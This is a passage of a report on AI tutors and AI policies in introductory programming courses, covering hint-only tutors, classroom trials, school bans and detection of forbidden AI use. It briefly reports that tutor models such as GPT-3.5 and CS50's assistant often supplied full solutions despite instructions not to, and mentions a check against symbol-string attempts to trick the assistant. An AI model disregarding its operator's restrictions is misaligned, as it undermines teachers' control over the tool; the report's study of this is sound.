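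Iris handles a question in four steps. The model first rates the question's relevance from 1 to 10, and if the rating is below 5, the student must rephrase it. Next, the model chooses which of the student's files to read, and it can look at the error messages from the student's last attempt to build the program. It then drafts a reply using those files, the exercise text and automatic test results. Finally, it checks the draft against its instructions and rewrites it if it gives too much away. Bassner and colleagues added this check because GPT-3.5, the model they used, tended to supply solutions even when told not to.

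CodeHelp, an earlier tool described by Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues in *CodeHelp* (2023), receives only what students enter in a form: the programming language, the relevant code, any error message and a question. The model writes two drafts of the answer, and the software prefers one that contains no block of code and nothing from a list of features the teacher wants to avoid. If the preferred draft still contains a block of code, a second model rewrites it without one. A teacher could use the list to exclude `sorted` and `set`, which would rule out the one-line answer to the second-largest exercise.

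Harvard's assistant for CS50 is presented as a rubber duck, a reference to programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a toy. The Harvard Independent quotes one of its instructions: "Do not provide full answers to problem sets". Students can chat with it or highlight lines of code for an explanation. *Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software also searches the lecture captions and gives the model the most relevant passages. A separate check looks for odd strings of symbols, which may be an attempt to trick the model into solving the homework, and ends the session if it confirms such an attempt. Students start with ten "hearts", use one for each question and get one back every three minutes. This limit saves money and is meant to make students think before they ask.

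A tutor can move from a general hint to a specific one only if it allows follow-up questions. CodeHelp didn't, because its designers thought the model was more likely to make mistakes in a long conversation. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tutor used in Taipei that did. A pupil who had to write code to determine whether a number is odd asked how to solve the problem, and the tutor asked what the pupil had tried. When the pupil had no idea, the tutor suggested using the remainder. The pupil asked whether the solution needed an `if`, and the tutor confirmed that it did. When the pupil then asked for the answer, the tutor again asked what the pupil had tried. By then it had named both parts of the solution, leaving only the syntax.

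It is unclear whether tutors generally adjust their help in this way. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, a 2026 paper, found no earlier study of whether a restricted tutor changes its help when a student stays stuck.

### What gets past the restrictions

A rule against writing code does not always keep the solution from the student. One CodeHelp user wanted to remove a character from a word and had written `word.remove(character)`, which fails because Python strings have no `remove` method. CodeHelp explained the error and recommended `word.replace(character, '')`, which is the corrected code. The filter looked for separate blocks of code, and this code was inside a sentence. The answer was more than a hint, though it may have been the right help for a student who had never heard of `replace`.

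CS50's assistant gave away more. In *Improving AI in CS50* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues analysed about 10 million messages and found blocks of code in 22% of the replies and 48% of the conversations. Some of that code was probably harmless, such as an example of a loop unrelated to the homework. But when the assistant offered "a basic example", it often supplied a full answer. The share of replies with code rose from 20% to 25% after the course switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so upgrading the model can weaken a restriction even if the teacher changes nothing else.

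The CS50 team tried instructions that told the assistant to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing errors. When teaching staff compared replies for debugging, they chose the old version 53% of the time and the new one, which some found too unhelpful, 46% of the time. They preferred later versions, which had sample conversations to imitate, about 60% of the time. These preferences don't show which version taught students more. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but teachers will still disagree about how much to tell a stuck student.

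### Hints, free use and no AI

Bassner's group later tested Iris on 275 TUM students, who worked on a programming task with Iris, ChatGPT or ordinary web resources. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports that both groups with AI scored significantly higher on the task than the group with web resources, but neither learned more about the concepts or got better at understanding code. Hints had avoided a loss that plain GPT-4 caused in Turkey, but ChatGPT caused no measurable loss in Munich, so there was none for Iris to prevent.

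TUM nevertheless warns in its summary that unrestricted AI leads to "less learning", which goes beyond what the experiment found. Iris did have one advantage, as the only tool that increased students' interest in the work itself (intrinsic motivation). That might lead to more practice over a semester, but a single-task experiment can't show whether it does.

Azimi's pilot lasted longer, seven weeks, but had only 33 participants, all master's students in a data analysis course. Sixteen used a coach that explained results and gave increasingly specific hints but wrote no code. They had 25 hints and at most fifteen minutes of AI per session, and wrote a short reflection at the end. The other seventeen used any AI tools they liked. Both groups had the same assignment scores and the same gains on a test of concepts such as fairness and data leakage. The coach's users became more confident, but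 many managed their hints badly, either using most of them on the first problems or finishing with most of them unused. With so few students, Azimi could have missed even a fairly large difference, and the assignments didn't show what the free-use group could do without AI.

A different restriction had a larger effect. *Knowledge Markers* (Mayr, 2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan (2026) in which one group of beginners could use AI only after explaining what they intended to do, a second could use it freely, and a third had none. The first two groups then lost access to the AI without warning, and all three had to find and fix a race condition, a bug that depends on which part of a program happens to run first.

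| Group | Fixed the bug without AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | 18 of 26 |
| AI only after explaining their intentions | 16 of 26 |
| Free use of AI | 6 of 26 |

The gap between the two AI groups is too large to be due to chance, though a single bug is a narrow test. As in Turkey, the restriction prevented most of the harm but left students no better off than those without AI. Requiring students to explain a plan also addresses delegation more directly than stopping the AI from giving code, because they have to think about the problem before getting help.

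Hints may be useful if they are withdrawn early enough. Pankiewicz and Baker (2024), in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, gave students in a first programming course automatic GPT-4 hints whenever their code failed to compile, but only for the first half of the problems in each module. In the second half, when nobody had hints, these students handled five of the six most common kinds of error better than students who had never received hints. Scaffolding theory recommends this sequence, but the result covers only compiler errors, which are a small part of programming.

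### A tutor that also chooses the exercises

Chung and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All the pupils had the same hint-only tutor. It received a sample solution with each question, so that its hints would be accurate, and was told not to reveal it. Half the pupils worked through exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of the next exercise based on how many serious attempts the pupil had needed and what they had asked the tutor.

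Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a final exam taken on paper without devices. This gain is larger than the median educational trial achieves. The researchers equate it with six to nine months of schooling, which is hard to take literally because the course lasted only five months. Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, and the gain seems to have come from the adaptive group spending more time and making more attempts on them.

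The trial does not show that the tutor helped, because every pupil had it. Chung and colleagues also gave the tutor several teaching styles and assigned pupils to them at random. All the versions withheld full solutions, and the style made no significant difference to exam scores. A teacher improving such a course may therefore gain more from working on the exercises than from rewording the tutor's instructions.

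### Teaching students what to ask for

Training students instead of restricting the tool has the advantage that the lesson also applies to ChatGPT. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, tested this in a first programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. They taught students to write requests with six parts: the role the AI should play, the learner's level, the code or error message, what the learner doesn't understand, what the AI must not provide, and how it should teach. For the second-largest exercise, such a request might read:

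> Act as a tutor for someone in their first month of Python. My function (pasted below) returns 4 for the list 4, 9, 7, and I don't see why it skips the 7. Don't show me corrected code. Ask me one question at a time until I find the mistake.

Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned all 1,024 students in the course to one of four lessons in week 8. Before the lesson, students usually pasted in their code and described the problem, but almost never told the AI what to leave out. The analysis covered the 431 students who completed every stage, including a pen-and-paper test at the end of the final exam, about six weeks later. The first three score columns below show ratings of students' requests, and the last shows their average on the exam.

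| Lesson | Typical time | Before | Straight after | Six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | Under 1 minute | 24% | 32% | 31% | 67% |
| Reading examples | 3 minutes | 24% | 64% | 39% | 71% |
| Choosing the parts of a request | 11 minutes | 24% | 69% | 40% | 69% |
| Choosing and writing them, with feedback | 37 minutes | 23% | 74% | 47% | 71% |

Students remembered some of what they had learned, especially after the longest lesson. The delayed test had only one question, though, in which students had to write a request that would help another student understand a database topic. It measured whether they could write a good request, but they may not bother to write one when homework is due in an hour.

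The differences in final exam scores could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of up to about 7.6 points (0.45 SD), which would count as a large effect in education. Every group got at least a reminder, so the trial can't show how much better any lesson is than none. In Nottingham, too, written advice reduced pasting without improving exam results. Both trials suggest that changing how students use AI is easier than getting them to learn more from it.

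### Weaker students and students with rules of their own

An early worry was that AI would help good students and hold back weak ones. Xiao and colleagues cite *The Widening Gap* (Prather and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that unguided use can widen the gap between stronger and struggling beginners, and on the "illusion of competence", in which learners mistake a fluent AI answer for their own understanding.

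Later results support part of this. In the Codex and Cologne experiments, AI helped mainly the students who already knew more. It did not set the weaker ones back, but the gap can still widen this way. A restricted tool may narrow it. In Taipei, the adaptive order of exercises raised beginners' scores by 0.22 SD but not those of pupils who already knew some Python. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) compared grades from a year with hint-giving tutors and a year without, and suggests that struggling students may benefit most. However, the students in those two years may have differed in other ways.

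Azimi found that the students who did best in either group had made rules for themselves. Some built a solution first and used AI only to check it. Others wrote the logic and left the syntax to the tool, or withheld part of the problem from it so that they had to think about that part themselves. Students who merely noticed that they relied on AI too much did not change how they worked. The students who made rules may simply have been more capable or more disciplined, so teaching the same rules to everyone might achieve less. But such rules take little effort to teach, and they still work when students use an unrestricted chatbot at home.

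### Competition from unrestricted tools

A hint-only tutor can't stop students from asking another chatbot for the answer. CS50 forbids this, and the Taipei trial disabled copying and pasting to keep pupils from leaving its platform, but a student can still type the exercise into a phone. Teachers can't see those conversations, so there is little direct evidence of how many students do this.

*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) describes a lab session in a large introductory course where students used an AI tutor and could turn off its restrictions by pressing "See Solution". Weaker students pressed the button more often, and did so close to the deadline because they had started later. If they behave the same way with ChatGPT, the students who most need the practice will be the first to abandon a hint-only tool. A course might therefore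 help them more by getting them to start earlier than by improving the hints.

Low use of the official tool is another warning sign. Of the 1,655 students in the three Munich courses that first offered Iris, only 221 sent it ten or more messages. Human tutors were also available, so the rest did not necessarily go to ChatGPT. In CodeHelp's first trial, about half of a class of 52 used it in any given week. The teacher had asked them to try it before calling for help in class, which may partly explain the difference.

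Stricter tutors may drive more students away. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 132 introductory students each used one of four assistants that differed in teaching style and in how much of the student's work they could see. Students gave the lowest ratings to the one that taught by asking questions and had full access to their work, and they felt it gave them less support in finishing the task. A question is probably more annoying from a tutor that can see the mistake than from one that can't. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) reports that students in another course rated a tutor built around the course material only slightly above general chatbots for learning.

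Azimi saw a few stuck students get around the limits even in the classroom, by looking at the screens of classmates with unrestricted AI. But some of the coach's users said that when they worked at home with ordinary chatbots, they caught themselves asking whether a question was worth a hint.

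## What teachers and students think, and the rules now in force

Students working at home decide whether to obey a course's rule on AI, so the rule's success depends partly on students and teachers accepting it. In surveys, most favour some limit, but few favour a full ban.

### Support for conditions

*Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who had taught programming or related subjects and 90 students who had taken such courses. Both groups chose the policy they preferred for students' use of AI in courses.

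| Preferred policy | Educators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed with conditions | 55.1% | 55.6% |
| Mostly open | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| Prohibited | 18.4% | 7.8% |
| Not sure | – | 16.7% |

Only nine educators and seven students chose a ban, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The true share of educators in favour of a ban could be anywhere from about 10% to 31% even if the sample were random, which it was not. Ma and colleagues used an online survey platform and asked people to pass the link on. Most respondents lived in the United States, and three in five of the educators had taught for three years or less. Of the 90 students, 70 had been programming for a year or less, so they resemble the people a ban would affect, although 38 were graduate students.

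The most popular answer, "allowed with conditions", covers very different rules. It fits BYU-Idaho's first course, which forbids students to generate any code, and also a course where students may generate all their code but are then interviewed about it. The educators who chose it generally wanted AI to support students' reasoning without producing the final answer. Some would have students explain AI-written code or disclose their use of AI. Those who preferred open policies often argued that advanced students should learn to use AI responsibly, or that AI helps people who would otherwise have no help. The question was about programming courses in general, and only 29 of the 50 educators taught an introductory one, so support for keeping AI away from beginners may be higher than 18%.

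Teachers and students disagreed more about what the conditions should be. Educators thought students learned most from asking AI for examples, explanations of code and help with concepts, and least from having it generate code. Students were more likely to want direct help when they were stuck. A teacher and a student could therefore both support allowing AI with conditions but disagree about whether it may show a stuck student the missing lines of code.

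In Ma and colleagues' survey, only 40% of students agreed that AI helped student learning, compared with 53% of educators. More than a third of students were neutral.

High-school teachers are more worried, but few want to exclude AI entirely. The College Board runs Advanced Placement (AP), a set of university-level courses taught in American high schools. Between April 2025 and June 2026, the College Board (2026) used surveys and focus groups to ask thousands of AP teachers about generative AI, which includes language models and image generators.

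Of the teachers surveyed, 92% worried that students would become too dependent on technology for basic tasks, and 90% that students would be less likely to develop critical thinking. Yet at the end of the 2024–25 school year, only 16% believed that generative AI should not be used in educational settings at all, while 10% actively encouraged appropriate use. Nine in ten agreed that schools have a responsibility to teach students to use it responsibly. The College Board does not give the number of teachers behind each percentage. The 16% figure is also a poor measure of support for barring beginners from AI, because a teacher who wanted to keep it out of only the first term of programming would not have agreed that it should be kept out of education entirely.

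In a separate College Board (2026) survey of more than 3,000 college teachers in computing and other fields, 74% said students were using AI to write essays.

Many schools have not told teachers or students what to do about generative AI. In September 2025, roughly a quarter of AP teachers worked in a school or district with no policy on generative AI, and 46% said they understood it to some extent but still needed guidance. The College Board also cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which only about a third of respondents said their school had formal guidelines for students' use.

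These answers are better evidence of which rules people will support than of which rules help beginners learn. Students in the Cologne experiments overestimated their progress when they had AI, and teachers often judge progress from homework that AI may have written. Teachers' reports are more useful when they describe behaviour. One AP teacher wrote that many students turn to AI automatically, even for easy assignments. This is a single account, but it matches the Cologne experiments, where some students asked for solutions to exercises they had not tried.

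### Three first courses at universities

At BYU-Idaho, computer science students do all foundational work themselves for the first two semesters, as the university explains in *Why Computer Science Students Spend Two Semesters Learning to Code* (2026). After that, the department expects them to use AI in their projects and to finish in a few weeks what would otherwise take a semester. The first course bars students only from using AI to generate code, although the title describes this as learning to code "before using AI".

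The department bases this order on what employers told it. Department chair Nathan Jack and other faculty members contacted companies including Apple, Google, Honeywell and Intel, along with government contractors and small start-ups. Employers wanted graduates who could use AI, but they described it as "a magnifier" that makes good programmers more productive and lets weak ones cause bigger problems. This is a plausible reason to teach the fundamentals, but it doesn't settle when to introduce AI, because employers can judge a graduate's skill without knowing whether two semesters without generated code produced it.

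In-person classes at BYU-Idaho include paper exercises in which students read code and write in pencil what it does. Jack says job interviewers will ask them to do the same. Teachers can see from these exercises who can trace a program, but not who can write one. BYU-Idaho gives no test results showing whether students learn more under the two-semester rule.

The other two courses keep the same limits throughout. EECS 183 at Michigan bars all AI, and Harvard's CS50 allows only its own assistant, which gives hints but not solutions. Suppose a student at each university can't see why the function for finding the second-largest number skips the 7. The Michigan student has to work it out or ask a person, the Harvard student can ask the course's assistant, and the BYU-Idaho student can ask a general chatbot about the idea behind the bug but must write the fix alone.

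None of the three policies comes with evidence that students learn more under it than under another rule. The CS50 team has counted how often its assistant provides code and asked staff which replies they prefer, but neither measures learning. A large course could compare rules by randomly assigning them to sections and giving all students the same supervised exam. It would be hard, though, to keep students in the stricter sections from using AI at home.

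### School districts that block AI

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced much broader restrictions, which cover every subject and many children who will never take a programming course.

*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) and *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools) describe New York's policy in detail. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale) describes how the Los Angeles district blocks the tools, and a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive how long the restriction would apply.

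| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils under the main ban | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What the district bars | School software that lets pupils use generative AI | Generative AI on district laptops and tablets |
| High schools | Supervised use in approved pilots and career courses | Blocked |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
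| Next step | Advisory group's report in April 2027 | Committee meetings until April 2027 |

New York's reasons resemble the case for barring beginners from using language models. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", and the school system warns that generative AI makes it easier for students to skip thinking they should do themselves. The school system also worries that AI will displace human contact and hands-on learning, but that concern matters more for a five-year-old than for a university programming student.

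Even so, New York City Public Schools makes an exception for career-readiness programs such as computer science, explaining that these courses may require certain AI tools to teach the skills employers want. High-school students may use the tools only for that purpose and under a teacher's supervision. A 16-year-old in one of these courses may therefore get more AI help with a program than a classmate gets with algebra, because the mathematics pilot allows only 20 minutes of AI a week, in class and never for homework. The main ban still covers younger pupils learning to code, although the city exempts centrally approved coding lessons from its screen-time limits.

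The five high-school pilots can include at most 50,000 students in general education classes, about 5% of the city's public-school students. One tool takes students through mathematics step by step and has them explain their reasoning. Another helps them spend a semester developing an AI solution to a problem in their community. The city chose writing and mathematics tools that leave the thinking to students, much as the hint-only programming tutors are meant to.

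New York had no measured results when it announced the ban, and the ban's design will make good ones hard to get. The moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at once, so the city can't compare those pupils with similar ones who have access to AI. High schools apply for the pilots, and those that do may have more enthusiastic teachers or better equipment. New York City Public Schools is still developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan for the pilots, and the advisory group will report before the school year ends. A backlash against an earlier draft policy led the chancellor to admit that it "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

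The Los Angeles school district previously let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools once they had completed a lesson on responsible online behaviour. It now blocks generative AI while it reviews how schools should use the technology and what safeguards they need. The decision surprised members of the school board, who had voted in June for limits on screen time but not for specific limits on AI. One member, Nick Melvoin, urged the district to publicise the change better. Education experts and students had mixed reactions, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026), and the district has published no evidence of how the change affects learning.

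A web filter called Lightspeed enforces the rule by blocking any site or app that it classifies as an AI tool. This works well enough for a chatbot with its own website. It is less suited to a code editor or search engine with AI built in, where the district may have to choose between blocking a useful program and letting the AI through. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, asks whether districts can technically carry out such bans at all, and answers that it is very difficult. By November, Los Angeles was also reviewing an announcement by Google that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, as reported by Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*

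The restriction also does little about homework. According to Dale, the district has no rule or technical means to stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices, unless they sign in with their school account. A student who owns a laptop can still paste an exercise into ChatGPT in the evening. If delegation does most of its harm in homework, as the study of Chinese schools suggests, the rule leaves much of that harm in place. Students who have only the district's laptop can't use ChatGPT to do their homework, but they also can't use it to get explanations.

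### An introductory course that requires AI

From autumn 2027, the College Board will make AI a compulsory part of AP Computer Science Principles, an introductory computing course. *College Board Delivers Another AI Ultimatum* (theodp, 2026), a post on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the requirements. Schools must ensure that every student has access to a district-approved AI tool that responds to written instructions. Students must also build an AI application, and the AP exam will include written questions about it.

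This project replaces one that now accounts for 30% of the score. According to the College Board's *Exam Overview*, students currently get nine hours of class time to write a program and make a video of it, and then answer two written questions. Multiple-choice questions make up the other 70%. The College Board's *AP Course and Exam Changes* only previews the new course content, and details may change before the final description, due in spring 2027.

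Students who have to build an AI application can still write the code themselves. For example, a student could write a vocabulary quiz by hand, with its own loops and conditions, that sends each answer to a language model for marking. The published requirements allow a teacher to ban generated code for the first months, but not to exclude AI from the whole course.

The College Board gives two reasons for the change. The first is that employers expect software engineers to be fluent in AI, and candidates stand out by understanding more deeply how to use it to design, debug and evaluate code, and when it is wrong. BYU-Idaho heard much the same from employers but postpones generated code for two semesters, so the two institutions differ mainly over the order in which to teach the skills. The second reason is teachers' support. More than 80% of those who teach the course told the College Board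 that material on generative AI would be very or somewhat useful to students. That is a good reason to cover the subject, but it doesn't show that beginners learn to program better with an AI tool, and there are no results yet because the course has not started.

The College Board keeps AI out of the work it scores in AP Seminar, a course on research and writing. Students may use AI responsibly while they learn, but they will write their essays without it, on a secure system with a supervisor present. Teachers in the College Board's research wanted limits that schools can enforce during the assessment.

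The College Board wants Computer Science Principles to match introductory university courses, and from 2028–29 students will also have to submit their project in a text-based language. Until then they can use block-based languages such as Scratch, where they can't forget a colon or misspell a command. Teachers will still be able to start with blocks, but students who switch to text late in the year will be learning new syntax with an AI assistant available to write it for them.

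On Slashdot, theodp suggests that teachers may have to give up the course unless their districts drop their opposition to AI. New York and Los Angeles do not face that choice yet, because New York's exception for career programs may already cover the course and the Los Angeles restriction is due to end before the new version starts. If Los Angeles extended the restriction unchanged, its high schools could not give students the required tool on district devices. They could still teach AP Computer Science A, which involves more programming and for which the College Board has announced no such redesign.

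## Catching forbidden use in work done at home

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping AI out of their own experiment on learning Trio. In their first pilot, 35% of the programmers in the group without AI used it anyway. They made the warnings stricter for the second pilot, but about 25% still used AI, for both the programming and the quiz. They then moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording and ran two more pilots with 20 people each. From the recordings, they confirmed that nobody in the group without AI had used it.

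The first pilot had only 39 participants across both groups, so the drop from 35% to 25% could be due to chance. Both rates may also be too low, because the researchers identified rule-breakers by seeing them copy the instructions or paste in code, and could have missed others. The later compliance can't be attributed entirely to screen recording, because the participants changed along with the platform. They were also paid crowd workers, not students with grades to worry about.

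### How many students break the rule

The best measurement from a real course comes from *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026), which looked for AI-written code in a second programming course, taught in C, at Purdue University. In spring 2026, staff reviewed the most suspicious work by hand and concluded that 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm (45.7%) had used AI on at least one assignment. The true share could be higher, because the reviewers gave students the benefit of the doubt and looked only at those their software ranked highest. But *Argus* doesn't report how many of the 267 admitted using AI.

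Students also admit to breaking such rules in anonymous surveys. Delphino (2025), in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, surveyed a class in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. Of the 49 students who gave valid answers, 28% said they had generated code with AI for an assignment when the teacher did not allow it. These students were not beginners, and the results leave out more than half the class. Delphino notes that the figure is close to the 20% to 30% that older studies found for ordinary plagiarism in computing, so AI may have replaced some cheating that would have happened anyway.

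The three sets of figures come from very different people, but a teacher who bans AI from homework can probably expect at least a quarter of the class to break the rule at some point.

### Clues in the finished program

One way to catch forbidden use is a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples to tell human work from a language model's. Classifiers for prose have a bad reputation. Azimi cites a 2023 test in which none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites another in which seven tools wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for two newer tools on essays from before ChatGPT. Even so, AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026)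 describes universities turning away from such tools.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors made for prose on code and found that they transferred poorly. Classifiers trained on code also have problems. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled 2 million code samples, including the output of 77 language models, and tested classifiers on programming languages and kinds of software missing from the training data. They rated performance "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar code, code written jointly by a person and a model, and code that a model had written to look human.

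A classifier built for a single course can do much better. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) cites one that identified ChatGPT's answers to introductory programming exercises with over 90% accuracy, and Racovan and colleagues cite another with nearly perfect results in a course that reuses its assignments. But the second was trained on the output of particular models, so a teacher might have to retrain it whenever students switch to a new model.

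A detector that does well on average can still do much worse on some programming languages. In *From Tokens to Files* (2026), the false-alarm rate for the worst language was about ten times the overall rate. Highlights on individual lines were much less reliable than verdicts on whole files, but a teacher might easily mistake a highlighted line for proof. In beginners' exercises, a student and a chatbot may also write exactly the same short loop, a problem that better software can't solve.

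An older method is to check programs for similarity. The best-known checker, MOSS, compares the submissions in a class to find students who copied from a classmate. It may miss students who each ask a chatbot for a solution, because their programs may not match. In one term at Purdue, staff flagged 267 students for using AI, while MOSS found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment. *Same Same But Different* (2025) found that programs by GPT-4 resemble one another more than programs by people do, so teachers can improve the chance of detection by adding AI-written solutions to the comparison. A match is still weak evidence. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) quotes MOSS's creators warning that it is not meant to detect plagiarism completely automatically.

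A teacher can also compare a program with the same student's earlier work. According to *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026), a sharp change in style can justify a closer look but isn't a substitute for it. The method seems badly suited to beginners, whose style should change as they learn. It would also miss students who had a language model write their programs from the first week.

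Many teachers look for features they haven't taught, such as `sorted` and `set` in the one-line answer to the second-largest exercise. One instructor told Gu and colleagues that about half the class lost marks on the first homework for using a function the course had not covered. The instructor had left that opportunity as a trap. This check takes little effort and is easy to explain, but it also catches students who learned the function from a book or an earlier course, and it misses those who remove such features from a model's code before handing it in.

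### Records of how students wrote the program

Records of a student's work in progress contain more evidence than the finished file. In the Purdue course, students write their programs on a university server, which saves a copy each time they compile and test. Racovan and colleagues' software, Argus, searches these copies for features the course hasn't taught and for sudden bursts of new code, such as 30 or more lines added at a rate of at least 15 a minute. It also flags assignments finished suspiciously fast. Argus combines these signs into a score, and staff read the work of the students with the highest scores.

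The researchers also ran Argus on earlier years of the same course. The average score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, before most students had access to good coding assistants. In 2026 it was 11.9. The low early scores suggest that honest work rarely scores high. But staff never reviewed the older programs, so nobody knows how many of those students they would have accused.

Exam results give the flags some further support. Flagged students averaged 61.9% on supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%. Random flags wouldn't produce that pattern. The pattern doesn't show that AI caused the low marks, because students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often.

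Some courses record every keystroke. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, examined 5.1 million keystrokes from a first programming course in 2019 and found that only 0.2% of the records contained a single insertion of more than 100 characters. AI-written code often arrives in much larger pieces. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise delegation to AI from the size and timing of changes. It wrongly flagged one of 219 real programming records, or about 0.5%.

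That rate is impressive, but Davalos and Zhang simulated the delegation by generating records with one or two large blocks of code early on and light editing afterwards. The real records came from short laboratory tasks, not homework. Students can also disguise their timing, as the researchers acknowledge.

Their classifier had much more trouble telling ordinary AI help from unaided work. This mostly helps a rule like BYU-Idaho's, which allows explanations, but it is a serious gap for a full ban like the one in EECS 183. A student who asks a chatbot on a phone why the loop skips the 7, and then types the missing lines, leaves much the same record as a student who worked it out alone.

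Honest work can also look like delegation. Davalos and Zhang give the examples of dictation, drafting in another editor, working offline and using templates from the teacher. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) describes an earlier keystroke tool that let students check their own files for signs of plagiarism. It flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with code that students had to paste in.

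### How many of the accusations would be wrong

Suppose that 60 of the 300 students in a course break the rule on an assignment, and that a detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest students.

| | Broke the rule | Kept the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 228 | 246 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

If the teacher accuses every flagged student, 12 of the 54 accusations, or 22%, are false. That share is much higher than the 5% error rate because the error rate applies to a large group of honest students.

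A teacher can also trust a flag less when fewer students cheat, because a larger share of the accusations will be false. If 137 of the 300 students cheated, roughly the Purdue rate, the same detector would produce about 96 correct accusations and 8 false ones. If only 15 cheated, it would produce about 10 or 11 correct accusations and 14 false ones.

Errors accumulate over a term. If an honest student has a 5% chance of a false flag on each of ten assignments, and the assignments are independent, the chance of at least one is:

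1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

About 96 of the 240 honest students would be falsely flagged at least once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that false flags also accumulated among applicants who submitted several essays. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, as in Davalos and Zhang's test, an honest student's chance of a false flag over ten assignments would fall to about 5%.

In practice, false flags on different assignments would not be independent. An honest student who drafts in another editor will do so every week and be flagged repeatedly. Fewer honest students would then be suspected, but the evidence against those few would look overwhelming.

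Human review can remove false flags. The Purdue staff cleared four of the 150 students with the highest scores after finding that these students had copied text from the assignment or used untaught features in a way that suggested real experience. Racovan and colleagues never treat a high score as proof, and Davalos and Zhang think a flag should do no more than start a conversation with the student.

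### What policing costs teachers

Three staff members at Purdue each spent about eight hours on the review, with a median of a minute and a half per student. Without the software, reviewing one student's history could take more than ten minutes. Pursuing a case takes far longer than spotting one. *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection* (2024) reports that 30 cases among 300 students over three terms took one to two hours of staff time per student, even though every student involved confessed. At that rate, the 267 students at Purdue would take between 267 and 534 hours.

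Gu and colleagues heard similar complaints. One instructor could have spent hours every day writing reports, and submitted only a quarter of the cases that staff had reported. Nine of the 13 instructors thought enforcing rules about AI was infeasible. One, whose syllabus treats submitting AI-generated code as misconduct, admitted that "honestly, that's an empty threat". Another had stopped restricting AI altogether, because even an expert struggles to prove to a disciplinary panel that a model wrote a program.

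Policing may also damage relations with students. Several instructors disliked enforcing the rules and worried about setting themselves against their students. Six had seen fewer students come to office hours. Many of those who stopped coming presumably ask a chatbot instead, but Gu and colleagues suspect that some stay away out of shame, or for fear that a teacher will notice they can't explain their own code. It would be bad if a ban had this effect, because beginners would then have only people to ask for help.

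Even when policing works, it mostly protects grades. Gu and colleagues compare prohibition without guidance to abstinence-only sex education. Some instructors in their study have stopped looking for offenders and rely on supervised tests.

The instructors in Tran and colleagues' study, at North Carolina State University, used to file many misconduct reports over AI, which took up too much of their time. Now they rarely file any and instead deduct marks for features that the class hasn't covered. They don't have to prove where the code came from, but a student who honestly learned a feature such as `sorted` elsewhere loses the marks too.

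### Who bears the errors and the ban

Some students will be falsely flagged more often than others. Those with some programming experience are more likely to use features the course hasn't taught. Typing rhythm differs between people writing in their first and second languages, so Davalos and Zhang want anyone who uses typing records to check the error rates for different groups first. Dictation is a particular concern because it can make text arrive in large blocks, and some students with disabilities depend on it.

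Monitoring also affects students whom nobody accuses. The North Carolina course, a first course in Python mainly for engineering students, bars AI from programming assignments. Students had to install Provena, a VS Code extension that records keystrokes and pastes so that an instructor can replay the work. Of the 73 students who answered Tran and colleagues' survey, half worried that Provena might misidentify their normal habits as cheating. Only 14% said it made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes, but the course is meant to build both habits. One student "felt like I needed to be right the first time".

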